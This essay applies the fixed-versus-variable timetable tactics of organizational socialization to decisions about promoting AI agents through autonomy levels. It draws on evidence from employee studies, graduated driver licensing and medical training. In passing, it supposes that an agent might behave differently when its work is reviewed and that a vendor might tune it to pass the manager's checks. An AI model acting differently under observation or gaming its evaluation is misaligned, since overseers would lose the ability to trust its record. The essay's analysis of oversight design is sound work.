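# Fixed or variable timetables for giving AI agents more autonomy: the Van Maanen and Schein model as a template

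## What did Van Maanen and Schein mean by fixed and variable timetables?

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns to fill a role in an organization. A recruit at a police academy goes through it. The process starts again at every later move, so an engineer who has just become a supervisor goes through it too. Some of it is training, but much of the rest is working out what colleagues expect, which habits from the last job no longer work, and how long people usually stay at one level before moving to the next.

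Organizations partly choose how long newcomers stay in a role before their next move. Some set the date in advance, while others wait until a superior thinks the newcomer is ready. In the 1970s John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein, of the Sloan School of Management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called these arrangements fixed and variable timetables, and predicted that the choice would affect how people later did their jobs.

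People who build or use AI agents now face the same kind of decision. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending payments. It often starts under close supervision, and someone has to decide when it may do more without asking. No published work appears to apply the fixed/variable distinction to that decision, so the comparison is an analogy, and how far it holds depends on what the original theory covers.

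### The tactics and the responses

Van Maanen and Schein (1977) first set out their theory in a working paper, *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, which was published as a chapter in 1979. They wanted to know what an organization can vary in how it handles newcomers, and how each variation affects the way newcomers take up their roles. In a custodial response, the newcomer performs the role as predecessors handed it down, while in an innovative response, the newcomer changes how the role is performed. For example, a new insurance clerk responds custodially by handling claims exactly as the last clerk did, and innovatively by reordering the steps or dropping a form that nobody reads.

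The theory has six pairs of opposed "tactics". The predictions below follow Epstein's account in *Socialization practices and their consequences* (1983), a later working paper from the same school.

| Tactic | What the organization chooses | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | To put newcomers through the same experiences as a group, as in boot camp, or to bring them in one at a time, as in an apprenticeship | Collective: custodial. Individual: either, depending on the people who do the training |
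| Formal or informal | To train newcomers apart from regular members, or to let them learn on the job | Formal: custodial. Informal: either, again depending on the trainers |
| Sequential or random | To lay out the steps that lead to a role, or to leave them unclear | Sequential: custodial. Random: innovative |
| Fixed or variable | To tell newcomers how long a stage lasts, or to leave the time open or unknown | Fixed: innovative. Variable: custodial |
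| Serial or disjunctive | To have experienced members groom their successors, or to provide no role models | Serial: custodial. Disjunctive: innovative |
| Investiture or divestiture | To accept the identity a newcomer arrives with, or to replace it | Investiture: innovative. Divestiture: custodial |

Van Maanen's 1978 article *People processing* (listed in MIT Sloan, 2022) adds a seventh pair, tournament or contest. In a tournament, one failure can mark a person as a loser for good, so people avoid risks and the predicted response is custodial. In a contest, everyone can compete again in the next round and performance decides who advances, which should encourage people to try things.

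These are tendencies, and they apply to a particular passage, meaning a move into the organization or across a boundary inside it. The same firm might put trainees on a fixed timetable and senior managers on a variable one. No organization uses one tactic alone. Epstein describes the set that would suit a place where members frown on new ideas: formal, collective, variable, tournament, sequential, serial and divestiture. Because a variable timetable is usually combined with other tactics, it is hard to tell how much of a workforce's conformity the timetable produced.

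### What makes a timetable fixed

On a fixed timetable, the organization sets the time to be spent in a stage and the newcomer knows it in advance. Van Maanen and Schein had in mind arrangements such as the "fast track" for management trainees, who must take a new assignment every year whether or not they would rather stay where they are. A set probation works similarly. A trainee who starts on March 1 with six months' probation knows that September 1 is the date that matters. (If the manager can still refuse to confirm the appointment on that date, the timing is fixed but the outcome is not. A pure fixed timetable would move the trainee on when the time was up.)

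On a variable timetable, the organization has not set the time of the newcomer's next move, or has not told the newcomer what it is. The move depends partly on someone judging the newcomer ready. In ordinary business careers, the standard example, it also depends on the state of the economy and on whether anyone senior has left, so a manager may think highly of a newcomer and have no post to offer.

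Epstein notes that a timetable is still variable if newcomers know the minimum time in a position but not the date they will actually move. By that definition, "at least three months, and then when your supervisor is satisfied" is a variable rule.

Readers can also confuse this tactic with sequential versus random socialization, since both concern what a newcomer knows about future stages. Sequential or random refers to the steps themselves, while fixed or variable refers to how long each one lasts. An apprentice may know that the next two grades are journeyman and master but not when either will come, which makes the process sequential and variable. If a graduate changes department every six months but never knows which department is next, the process is random and fixed. The distinction matters because Van Maanen and Schein predict that clear steps make people conform, while clear dates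 leave them freer to innovate. Telling newcomers "everything about the career path" would give them both clear steps and clear dates, and so push them in both directions.

### From timetable to behaviour

Van Maanen and Schein expected fixed timetables to lead to innovative responses because a known schedule reduces the anxiety that comes with any passage. People entering a new role are anxious partly because they don't yet understand what is going on around them. Knowing when the next move will come removes one large source of uncertainty. They then have less need to search their superiors' remarks for hints about their prospects or to seek safety in doing what everyone else does, which leaves them room to perform the role differently.

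A drawback of a fixed timetable is that colleagues know it too, so they notice when someone stays in a stage longer than scheduled or leaves it early. In Epstein's account, people who are on schedule tend to regard those who are off it as deviants, often as failures, and keep apart from them. The theory doesn't predict how the off-schedule person then behaves. This gap matters because any fixed scheme that allows holding someone back will put some people off schedule.

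A variable timetable has the opposite effect. Newcomers don't know when they will move to the next stage, so they base their expectations on rumour and on what happened to earlier recruits. These clues are often ambiguous, which causes frustration, anxiety and confusion. Gatekeepers, the people who can promote newcomers or hold them back, become powerful. Newcomers conform to reduce their anxiety, and the response is custodial.

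This second chain seems to involve two mechanisms that needn't occur together. One is newcomers' anxiety about not knowing when they will be promoted, and the other is the gatekeeper's discretion, which gives even a calm newcomer a reason to please whoever decides on promotions. Each relates to a different half of the definition of "variable". If a company keeps a strict schedule secret, newcomers don't know the date, but their supervisors have no discretion. If a company has no schedule but publishes an exact pass mark, the date is open, so the timetable counts as variable. Yet newcomers can work out how close they are, and a supervisor who simply applies the mark has little power. The theory groups both companies with one where the boss decides on a hunch, but the three probably wouldn't all produce the same behaviour.

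The anxiety mechanism has a further problem. In several of the other tactics, low anxiety is the reason for expecting *custodial* responses. Formal training, a known sequence of steps and an available role model all make newcomers more comfortable, and the prediction is that comfortable newcomers conform. Why should the comfort of a known date do the opposite? Epstein tries to put the whole theory on one scale, on which too little anxiety and too much both suppress innovation and a moderate amount permits it. The idea draws on research by Pelz and Andrews, who found a use for "creative tension" among scientists and engineers, meaning some uncertainty combined with a fairly high level of security. But fixed timetables fit the scale badly. Epstein's text gives innovation as the likely response to them, while the summary table allows for either response. (This pair was also the only one of the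 seven whose prediction failed when Epstein tested the theory at a computer firm.)

The scale is Epstein's addition, so the misfit doesn't directly refute the original, but it does suggest that anxiety can't be the whole explanation. A more plausible reading is that formal training and role models show newcomers what to do, whereas a timetable shows only when they will move. If the date will arrive however they behave, they gain nothing by conforming. The prediction would then depend on a promise that conduct will not change the date, and it would weaken as soon as a supervisor could postpone the move.

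### Innovation is not the same thing as harm

Van Maanen and Schein were predicting how people take up a role, not how much damage they do in it, and neither of their two responses measures safety. An insurance clerk who finds a quicker way to detect fraud is innovating, and so is one who finds a way to skip the fraud check. A custodial clerk will keep up both good and bad procedures, including any shortcuts the previous clerk passed on.

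Schein had earlier distinguished rebels, who reject all of an organization's norms and values, from conformists, who accept all of them, and creative individualists, who accept only the pivotal ones. Pivotal norms are those the organization can't do without, and creative individualists feel free to depart from the rest. The danger of an innovation would then depend largely on whether it leaves the pivotal norms alone. Epstein places rebellion and conformity together at the non-innovative end, arguing that someone busy fighting the system has no energy left to create anything. Both can follow from high anxiety, so on this account a manager who chose a variable timetable to get obedience might also get some rebels.

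The theory also doesn't imply that either timetable is better in general. If the predictions are right, a research laboratory that wants new ideas has a reason to fix its dates, while a nuclear plant that wants operators to follow procedure has a reason to leave them open. Someone supervising an AI agent is often closer to the plant's position, at least when the agent handles money or can access live systems. But the argument about anxiety concerns human beings, so an AI agent may not respond to a timetable at all.

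### Autonomy levels for AI agents

To ask when an agent should advance, one needs stages for it to advance through. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, supply a set of five. They define an AI agent as a software system containing one or more AI models that operates in some environment and takes actions there. Its autonomy is the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. An agent's autonomy level, accordingly, is how much it may do before a person must approve or step in. (In their own definition the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI. An agent that answered only to a second agent could therefore have an involved user and no human supervision. For questions of risk, the human's involvement is the part to track.)

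Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Autonomy is also separate from what Feng and colleagues call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has little agency but a lot of autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback. A developer can therefore raise or lower an agent's autonomy without changing its model or tools, so it makes sense to speak of promoting or demoting the agent.

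The five levels are named after the role left to the user. Suppose an online shop has been charging some customers twice, and a programmer has a coding agent that can read and edit the shop's code, run tests and release new versions to the live site.

- Level 1, the user as operator. The programmer looks for the bug and decides what to change. The agent explains a function when asked, or suggests the next line, and no suggestion takes effect until the programmer accepts it.
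- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the programmer edits it, perhaps keeping the payment code and giving the agent the tests to write. They work in parallel, and the programmer can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent plans the repair and carries it out, but comes back for information and preferences, such as whether affected customers should get automatic refunds. The programmer can comment, pause the work and request changes. There may be no way to take direct control or to edit the agent's output freely.
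- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent finds the bug, repairs it and tests the repair without consulting anyone. It stops when it meets an obstacle it can't get past, such as a missing password, or when it reaches an action that needs a signature. The programmer may have specified beforehand that releasing code to the live site is one of these.
- Level 5, the user as observer. The agent does all of this and releases the new version too. The programmer can read the activity log and can shut the agent down, with no control in between.

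The steps differ in size. Going from level 3 to level 4 ends the regular conversation about the work and leaves the programmer protected mostly by approval requests, which help only as far as the programmer pays attention to them. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4, along with the difficulty an agent may have in telling which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also point out that when a simple click is enough to let a level 4 agent produce a risky result, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent. If the programmer has stopped reading the requests, the agent is in effect already at level 5, and an official promotion might change very little.

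The framework sets no period that an agent should serve at one level before it moves to the next. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision for the developer, and suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may run. A developer could add the counterpart of a fixed timetable by setting a waiting period before an agent may be put to a given use. Promoting the agent once its measured performance was good enough, however long that took, would be the counterpart of a variable timetable.

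The second option involves more than one tactic, though. Promotion on performance leaves the date open, for which the theory predicts custodial behaviour. If an agent that fails can be demoted and then try again, the arrangement is also a contest, for which the theory predicts innovation. Epstein's account has no weights for deciding which prediction would prevail. Permanently barring an agent after one serious error would remove the conflict by turning the contest into a tournament, for which the theory also predicts custodial behaviour.

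## Did the predictions hold for employees, and could they hold for AI agents?

In 1986 the management scholar Gareth Jones turned Van Maanen and Schein's theory into a questionnaire and reversed its prediction about timetables. Jones argued that people who can see the path ahead don't want to risk it, so a fixed timetable should produce custodial responses. A variable timetable leaves newcomers uncertain, which Jones expected would lead them to work things out for themselves and change the role. Both sides agree that a known date reassures people, but they disagree about whether reassured people experiment or leave the role as it is.

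Thomas (1999) describes Jones's study in a doctoral thesis on newcomers to the British Army and a professional services firm. Jones surveyed 102 MBA graduates, using five statements for each of six tactics, which did not include tournament or contest. He grouped the tactics into institutionalized and individualized socialization. In institutionalized socialization, the organization plans the newcomer's early months, using investiture and collective, formal, sequential, fixed and serial tactics. Individualized socialization uses the opposite tactics and leaves newcomers largely to find their own way. Jones predicted that institutionalized socialization would make people custodial. Van Maanen and Schein had predicted the opposite effect for two of its tactics, fixed timetables and investiture.

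Graduates who reported institutionalized tactics did tend to take a more custodial approach to their jobs. They were also clearer about what the job was, more satisfied with it and less inclined to quit. But serial tactics and investiture, which amount to role models and support from colleagues, were the strongest predictors of these results. The fixed timetable was one of the four weaker predictors.

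### Timetables come bundled with other tactics

Graduates in Jones's sample who reported a fixed timetable mostly also reported a clear sequence of steps, and the two scales correlated at 0.70. A scale should be more consistent internally than with a scale that measures something else, and Thomas points out that these two were not.

In a made-up example, clear steps make people more custodial, with an effect of 0.4 on the same scale as the correlations, and fixed dates have no effect. Fixed dates would still correlate with custodial responses at 0.28 (0.70 × 0.4), only because employers that lay out the steps usually set dates too. If fixed dates instead encouraged innovation, as Van Maanen and Schein thought, with an effect of 0.2, the correlation would be 0.08, still very slightly towards custodial. Statistical controls can in principle separate the two tactics, but with scales this similar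 they need more data than 102 graduates provide.

Later researchers usually combined the six tactics into a single score running from individualized to institutionalized, so they didn't test the predictions for each tactic separately. Ashforth and Saks (1996) did this in *Socialization tactics*, surveying business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Graduates with more institutionalized experiences reported less attempted and actual role innovation, less stress, and more commitment to the employer, but those with more individualized experiences rated their own performance higher.

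This result supports Jones more than the original theory. The package that went with less stress also went with less innovation, which counts against the idea that relieving anxiety frees people to experiment. But the result provides very little evidence about the timetable itself. Van Maanen and Schein also expected custodial responses to four of the six tactics in the package (collective, formal, sequential and serial), so they could have predicted the overall result without changing their view of fixed dates.

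Military training is an extreme example of the same problem. British Army recruits know the order of their training and the timetable for each stage, but they also train in groups, apart from regular soldiers, under experienced role models. If recruits conform by the end of training, the fixed timetable may have contributed, or it may have been the only part of the training that worked against conformity.

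Thomas also reports that in 1997 Ashforth, Saks and Lee compared models with one, three and six dimensions to find out how many separate tactics people's answers reflect. The six-dimension model fitted best, which is a reason to stop combining the tactics. But none of the models fitted well, since no index of fit rose above 0.81 and researchers normally want more than 0.9.

### What the pooled studies add

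A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies, which makes the estimates steadier but doesn't separate the bundled tactics. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, 2007) pooled 70 studies and found general support for a model in which an employer's tactics affect how well newcomers adjust, which in turn affects satisfaction, performance and turnover. The paper also recorded whether each study measured its predictors separately or as a composite, in case this altered the results.

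Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina published a second meta-analysis in the same year. *Organizational Socialization*, a 2020 research summary from the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development (QIC-WD), covers both. Socialization tactics were moderately associated with job satisfaction, commitment and intentions to quit, but only modestly with job performance and actual turnover. Support from colleagues, and recognition of what newcomers already bring, had the strongest links to outcomes.

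By 2024 the pooled evidence covered many more studies. All the tactics combined correlate at 0.24 to 0.40 with measures of adjustment (role clarity, task mastery, acceptance by colleagues and a sense of fitting in). Fixed timetables and clear sequences, combined without the other tactics, correlate at 0.43 with role clarity and 0.23 with task mastery. Squaring these two correlations gives the share of variation that the measures have in common, about 18% and 5%. None of these figures is for fixed timetables alone.

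They also concern a different outcome, role clarity. A newcomer who is perfectly clear about the role can either preserve it or change it, so a correlation with role clarity can't show whether Jones or Van Maanen and Schein were right.

### The trouble with asking newcomers

Researchers have mostly learned about tactics by asking newcomers. A typical statement in Jones's questionnaire is "This organization puts all newcomers through the same set of learning experiences." A newcomer may not know whether that is true. A newcomer who enjoys the job may also credit the employer with more planning than it did, and that alone would produce a correlation between institutionalized tactics and satisfaction.

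Thomas notes that the samples consisted mainly of university graduates, especially from business schools, who had gone to work for many employers. The researchers had no independent record of what those employers did, so they couldn't tell a real difference between two firms from a difference in how two people answered the questionnaire. QIC-WD warns against using the questionnaire where everyone already knows the arrangements. If all trainees have the same six-month schedule, any variation in their answers about it is spurious.

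Structured programmes and caution may go together even if neither affects the other, because employers may use these programmes for jobs in which they want people to follow procedure, and hire cautious people for those jobs. QIC-WD states that there is no evidence so far that socialization tactics directly cause the outcomes, and calls for experiments. An experiment on timetables would randomly assign trainees in the same firm either to get a fixed date or to wait for a supervisor's decision.

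### An innovative group without a timetable

Epstein looked at timetables separately, in the main engineering group of a computer firm given the pseudonym LINC. Because LINC had a reputation for innovation, the theory implied that it should use the tactics that lead to innovative responses, including a fixed timetable. Epstein interviewed 13 supervisors for about an hour each and counted how many described each practice.

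Only the prediction about timetables failed. All eight supervisors who discussed career timetables said the organization didn't set any. Eleven supervisors mentioned that projects varied in length, from three months to five years, which would have made a schedule hard to keep. The company had been growing by more than 20% a year, and one supervisor thought career planning probably didn't matter when the company needed people at every level.

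Epstein suggests that the engineers weren't anxious because the uncertainty affected everyone, so nobody could fall behind a schedule that colleagues were keeping to. Fast growth also meant frequent moves, and technical work gave engineers tangible evidence of how well they were doing. The paper also reports that all 13 supervisors held annual salary reviews, and that LINC suggested two to three years' experience at one engineering grade before the next. So although the timetable was variable, an engineer could still make a fair guess at the pace. That is closer to having a published pass mark than to being promoted on a boss's hunch.

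The study is weaker evidence than its six successful predictions out of seven suggest. Epstein never measured whether LINC was innovative, but assumed it was, based on a company document, an earlier outside study of the firm and the character of the industry. The study also lacked a comparison with a less innovative group, whose supervisors might have described many of the same practices. Supervisors reported what they believed they did, which may differ from what newcomers experienced.

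LINC also chose its people for their individuality, which Epstein attributes to selection rather than socialization. If the engineers were already inventive when they arrived, the lack of a timetable may not have affected how inventive they were.

Epstein forecasts that with further growth, LINC might have to standardize its career paths, which would make them more fixed and more sequential and might reduce innovation overall. This is odd because the original theory predicts that fixed dates help innovation. Here, too, dates and steps would change together, so even if the forecast came true, it wouldn't show which of them was responsible.

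Jones's version probably has somewhat more support, because the institutionalized package is associated with custodial responses. But the evidence is too weak to establish either prediction about timetables, even for business graduates. Anyone designing a timetable for an AI agent can therefore borrow only a list of mechanisms by which a timetable might matter, not a finding about employees, and some of those mechanisms require a human being.

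### The parts that need a person

Suppose a company hires a clerk and installs an AI agent on the same day, both to process supplier invoices. For the first three months, a manager must approve every payment either one proposes.

The clerk may worry about whether the job will last. Whether an AI model can have anything like worry is disputed, but the manager can check whether the agent has any information about the timetable without settling that. An agent acts on what it learned in training and on the material it receives while working, such as instructions, documents and tool results. If none of this mentions the three months, the agent can't respond to them. An employee nearly always knows about being on probation, but someone has to decide whether to give an agent that information.

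If the instructions do mention the timetable, the agent's behaviour might change. Models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people being careful during a trial period, and an agent could reproduce that pattern without feeling anything. This is speculative, but the manager could easily test it by giving copies of the agent the same thousand invoices under three sets of instructions: one with a date on which approval will stop being necessary, one in which the manager will decide when the agent is ready, and one that mentions neither. Only the timetable would differ between the groups. The research on employees lacks this kind of experiment, and with agents the choice of group wouldn't affect anyone's career.

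Comparison with a cohort changes more drastically for agents. The clerk can look at others who started at the same time, and may feel like a failure if they all advance first. Ten copies of an agent, running the same model with the same instructions, are more like one trainee than ten. If one copy pays a convincing forged invoice, the others would probably pay it too, although some randomness in their output means they might not. The manager is judging the model together with its instructions and tools, so it would make little sense to hold back the copy that was caught and promote the other nine.

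The social pressure remains, but it falls on people rather than the agent. If a rival's agent already pays invoices without approval, the company's vendor has a reason to push for its own agent's promotion, and the manager may have to explain to a superior why the company is behind.

Employees and agents may also differ in how much they learn on the job. After three months, the clerk knows which supplier always gets its own bank details wrong, but an agent may not. If the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to input) stay the same and the agent keeps no notes, it retains nothing from earlier dealings with that supplier, so a three-month wait leaves it no better prepared.

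An agent with a memory is more like the clerk, because it can save notes from one task and read them before the next. That helps only if the notes are good. If the manager twice skipped a check because a payment was urgent, the agent might record that the check is optional. A replacement agent that reads its predecessor's notes goes through something like serial socialization, and may pick up its bad habits along with its useful ones.

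Retraining can improve the agent too, but it creates a different problem for the timetable. If the vendor installs a new version of the model in week ten, most of what the manager has observed concerns the old one. The new version may well be better at the job, and much of the old record may still be relevant, but the manager has to find out how much. A rule that counts three months from the first installation would ignore the change.

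One common reason for probation, that newcomers need time to learn, applies only to some agents. An agent that neither remembers nor gets retrained doesn't change during a waiting period, so the wait can reduce risk only through what people do in the meantime, such as checking results or repairing faults in the payment system.

### The parts that may carry over

The information a gatekeeper gathers during a stage doesn't depend on the newcomer's psychology. It may be better for agents, since software can log every action and the manager can replay a difficult case. But three months of approved payments mostly show what the agent proposes when someone else has the final say. They reveal little about what happens after a bad payment goes through, because the manager has been stopping those. A clerk's probation has the same gap, but the manager can learn something by asking the clerk how a bad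 payment could be recovered. An agent's answer is less informative, because the agent might give an excellent one and still not act on it.

The gatekeeper's power over permissions carries over almost completely to AI agents. A manager can take away an agent's payment rights in an afternoon, with no notice period or appeal. Power over conduct carries over less well. The clerk has a reason to please the manager long before any decision, but an agent with no information about the decision can't work towards it.

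However, developers can also use reviewers' approvals and rejections as training data, which makes the approved kinds of action more likely. Or they can test twenty versions of the agent and release the one that reviewers liked best. Either method would produce conformity without any anxiety. This is closer to what happened at LINC, where supervisors got the behaviour they wanted mainly by choosing the right people, than to the process Van Maanen and Schein described. But neither method gives the agent any reason to look at the small print on an invoice if the reviewers never look at it.

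The incentive to appear ready applies to AI agents too, most obviously through the vendor. If the vendor earns more from an agent that works without approval, it has a motive to pick straightforward invoices for the trial or to tune the agent to whatever the manager is known to check. The agent could also behave differently when someone is reviewing its work, if its training rewarded that.

The choice of timetable matters here, even though the agent may be indifferent to it, because the vendor is now in the newcomer's position. If the manager decides on promotion, the vendor has a reason to make the agent's record look good. A truly fixed date removes that reason, but it also removes the manager's power to stop an agent that has done badly.

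### Treating agents as new hires

People who sell or manage AI agents often compare them to new hires, and the comparison has some merit. Companies have long experience of delegating to people they don't yet trust. They give a new clerk a low spending limit, require a second signature above it, and raise the limit later. These controls don't depend on knowing what the clerk is thinking, so they can also work for an agent whose reasoning is equally hard to inspect. A company that thinks of an agent as a new hire is also less likely to hand over the whole job on the first day just because a demonstration went well.

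The objections become serious when the comparison is about trust rather than controls. A manager who has watched a clerk handle difficult invoices sensibly can assume that the clerk won't send the company's bank password to a stranger who asks for it, even if this has never come up, because people who can do the hard parts of a job usually have that much sense. An AI model's abilities can be more uneven, and success on difficult invoices is weaker evidence that it will handle an easy but unfamiliar request. So the same record should probably justify less new freedom for an agent than for a person, at least outside the kinds of task that the record covers.

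AI agents also differ from employees in scale. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy might make a few mistakes in a morning, but an agent with the same misunderstanding might make thousands, because many copies of it can run at once. The company can limit the damage by capping the total that all the copies may pay in an hour. It would miss this control if it took the comparison with employees literally and set a separate limit for each copy.

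Finally, a clerk who cheats can lose wages and reputation and, in serious cases, be prosecuted. Employers trust new hires partly because of those consequences, which an AI agent doesn't face. If a company wants someone to have a stake in the agent's good behaviour, it has to hold people responsible, for instance through a contract that makes the vendor reimburse wrongful payments, or by naming a manager who answers for the decision to let the agent make payments without approval.

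## Which kind of timetable reduced harm among new drivers and trainee doctors?

The studies of business graduates didn't measure accidents or errors, but road authorities do record accidents. Since the 1990s, many of these authorities have made new drivers wait before driving alone. Medical training, by contrast, has been moving from a set number of years towards promotion on demonstrated competence.

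### Three stages and a minimum wait

Graduated driver licensing gives a new driver more freedom in three stages. With a learner's permit, the driver must have a licensed adult in the car. A restricted licence (called intermediate in the US) lets the driver go out alone, but usually not late at night or with a full car of friends. A full licence removes those limits. The law sets a minimum time on the permit, often six or 12 months, and may set minimum times or ages for the later stages. The first US programme dates from 1996, and all 50 states now have one.

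By Epstein's definition, many of these timetables are variable. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Final Regulatory Impact Statement*, a learner in New Zealand can take an hour-long practical test after six months, and a restricted driver can take a second, shorter test after another 18 months. Drivers know the earliest possible date but not when they will pass. The minimum also constrains only some drivers. Of the New Zealanders under 25 who got a learner licence in 2023, 62% had not reached the restricted stage 12 months later, although they could have taken the test after six.

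In some places, drivers must also avoid crashes and traffic convictions to advance. Researchers call this contingent advancement, and it resembles giving an AI agent more autonomy based on its measured performance.

### What a longer wait does to crash rates

Good evidence supports graduated licensing as a whole. The Cochrane review *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* covered 34 studies, all of which reported fewer crashes among teenage drivers, but the evidence didn't show which parts of the programmes had the biggest effect. Masten, Thomas and colleagues (2015) pooled 14 studies for the US road safety agency in *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws*. Crashes were 16% lower among 16-year-olds and 11% lower among 17-year-olds, with no reliable change at 18 or 19.

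Masten and colleagues also sorted the programmes by how long learners had to hold the permit. The table gives the change in crashes per head of population at each age.

| Minimum time on permit | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12% fewer | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| 9 months | 24% fewer | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
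| 12 months | 40% fewer | 23% fewer | No reliable change | 3% fewer |

The 12-month figures are weaker evidence for a longer wait than they appear, because they come from only two programmes, which may have differed from the others in more than the length of the permit. In the same studies, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by 29% in programmes that required no set amount of supervised driving, but by only 15% in those that required 50 hours. Few people would take this as proof that practice is bad for drivers, and the permit comparison doesn't prove that a 12-month permit prevents 40% of crashes either.

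Masten and colleagues combined the few estimates that isolate the permit period from the rest of the programme and found no reliable effect at age 16 or 17. This isn't decisive either, because they had at most four estimates for each age and none specifically for a 12-month period.

Other reviewers are more confident about the longer wait. *Reviewing Graduated Driver Licensing Components*, from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, lists a 12-month learner period among the measures with the best-quantified benefits. The New Zealand officials who relied on that review add that learners have to spend the time practising with a supervisor. *The effectiveness of mandating supervised driving practice requirements* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, found consistent support for longer permit periods but mixed evidence for any particular number of practice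 hours. Twelve months is probably better than six, but how much better is uncertain.

### Better drivers, or less driving?

If new drivers must hold a permit for 12 months, a teenager who gets one at 16 can't drive alone before 17. Crashes per 16-year-old would therefore fall even if the wait made nobody a better driver. A learning curve in *Learning to Drive Safely* shows that crash rates are low while an adult is in the car, jump to their highest level when the driver gets a licence, and then drop quickly for about six months. A longer permit period delays that jump, and might also make it smaller by improving drivers' skill.

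Evidence on supervised practice is hard to interpret. In *Review of Queensland's Learner Driver Program*, Newstead, Gao and Rampollard (2025) compared Australian states that required different amounts of supervised driving. Provisional drivers, who have just begun driving alone, had crash rates four to six times higher in Western Australia, which required 50 hours, than in Victoria and New South Wales, which required 120. An extra 70 hours of practice is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The states also differ in other ways, as Newstead and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Victoria doesn't let anyone drive alone before 18.

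Within Queensland, learners who logged more hours did not crash less. But most logged just over the required 100, and some may have stopped recording at that point, so there was little variation to study. Using a professional instructor went with 23% lower odds of a crash in the first six months of driving alone. (Families who pay for lessons may also be more careful in other ways.)

Restrictions on what a driver may do seem to matter at least as much as the length of the wait. Masten and colleagues summarize a study by McCartt and colleagues that compared US states' fatal crash rates for drivers aged 15 to 17 in 2010. Delaying licensing by six months was associated with a 7% lower rate, and delaying it by a year with a 13% lower rate. Banning teenage passengers was associated with a 21% lower rate, and banning driving after 9 pm with an 18% lower rate. In Queensland, Newstead and colleagues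 found that crash risk was generally highest in the first year of the second provisional stage, which has fewer restrictions. They didn't expect this and want the authorities to investigate it urgently.

A night-driving ban protects people even if the driver learns nothing while it lasts. For an AI agent that retains nothing between tasks, such a ban is therefore easier to copy than a waiting period that depends on the driver improving with practice.

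### Did the rules prevent crashes or postpone them?

In 2011 Masten and two colleagues at the University of North Carolina published a study of fatal crashes that made the benefit look much smaller. According to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011), graduated licensing was associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds, whom the restrictions no longer covered. The 12% rise can offset most of the 26% fall if 18-year-olds normally have more fatal crashes than 16-year-olds. MDedge, a medical news service, reports the study's estimates as 1,348 fewer crashes involving 16-year-old drivers since 1996 and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. On those figures, the increase offset about four-fifths of the reduction.

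The researchers suggested a reason, quoted in *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011). They described supervised driving as "co-driving" and said teenagers can't learn self-regulation or full responsibility for a car until they drive alone. A longer permit period leaves less time to learn those things before the restrictions end at 18.

The extra crashes at 18 might instead involve people who never went through the stages, because in most states the rules apply only to beginners under 18 and a teenager can avoid them by waiting. That would support extending the rules to older beginners rather than shortening them. Some evidence fits this explanation. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) found a high rate of injury crashes in the first year among people who got their licences at 18. *Licensing Examination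 and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) studied 136,643 people aged 16 to 24 and found that applicants under 18, who had to follow the full set of rules, did better on the licence examination than older applicants, who were exempt. New Jersey, unusually, also applies its rules to 18-year-old beginners, and crashes at 18 fell there.

Foss, who also worked on the 2011 study, added in its defence that programmes restricting both night driving and passengers saved many more 16-year-olds without a matching increase in deaths at 18.

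The 2015 meta-analysis doesn't settle the dispute. It found no reliable change in crashes among 18-year-olds alone, and its estimates for fatal crashes in that group were compatible with anything from a 2% fall to a 19% rise. Studies that grouped 18- and 19-year-olds together showed 9% more crashes. Both sets of estimates mix drivers who went through graduated licensing with drivers who avoided it.

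In 2007 the Australian state of Victoria extended its learner period from six to 12 months and began to require 120 hours of practice. *The Victorian Graduated Licensing System* (2017), an evaluation of the stronger rules, found 19.2% fewer casualty crashes in the first year of driving among drivers licensed at 18 to 20, relative to fully licensed drivers. There was no equivalent reduction in the second or third year, and in the fourth year the rate for all drivers licensed at 18 to 23 rose by 18.2%. Waiting until 18 can't explain that rise, because Victoria didn't allow anyone younger to drive alone.

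However, similar percentages can represent different numbers of crashes. If a thousand new drivers would have had 20 casualty crashes in their first year and ten in their fourth, a 19% cut in the first year would prevent about four crashes, and an 18% rise in the fourth would add about two. Victoria's drivers may still have had fewer crashes overall, but the reduction would be smaller than the first-year result suggests.

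### Training doctors by the calendar or by competence

In time-based medical training, a doctor spends a set number of years in a specialty and takes examinations along the way. Competency-based training starts from a list of what a specialist must be able to do, and trainees advance by demonstrating those abilities. *Competence By Design* (Frank, Karpinski and colleagues, 2024) describes Canada's national version for postgraduate doctors as "time-variable".

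Much of the judging consists of entrustment decisions, in which a supervisor decides how closely a trainee must be watched on a specific task. On a common scale, the trainee first observes, then does the task with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor on call, then alone, and finally supervises others. A trainee surgeon might be ready to remove an appendix with the supervisor elsewhere in the building but still need the supervisor at the table for a bowel operation. Unlike a driving licence, which covers nearly everything a driver does, entrustment can progress at a different speed for each task. An AI agent's permissions can also be set task by task, with small refunds at one level and payments to new suppliers at another.

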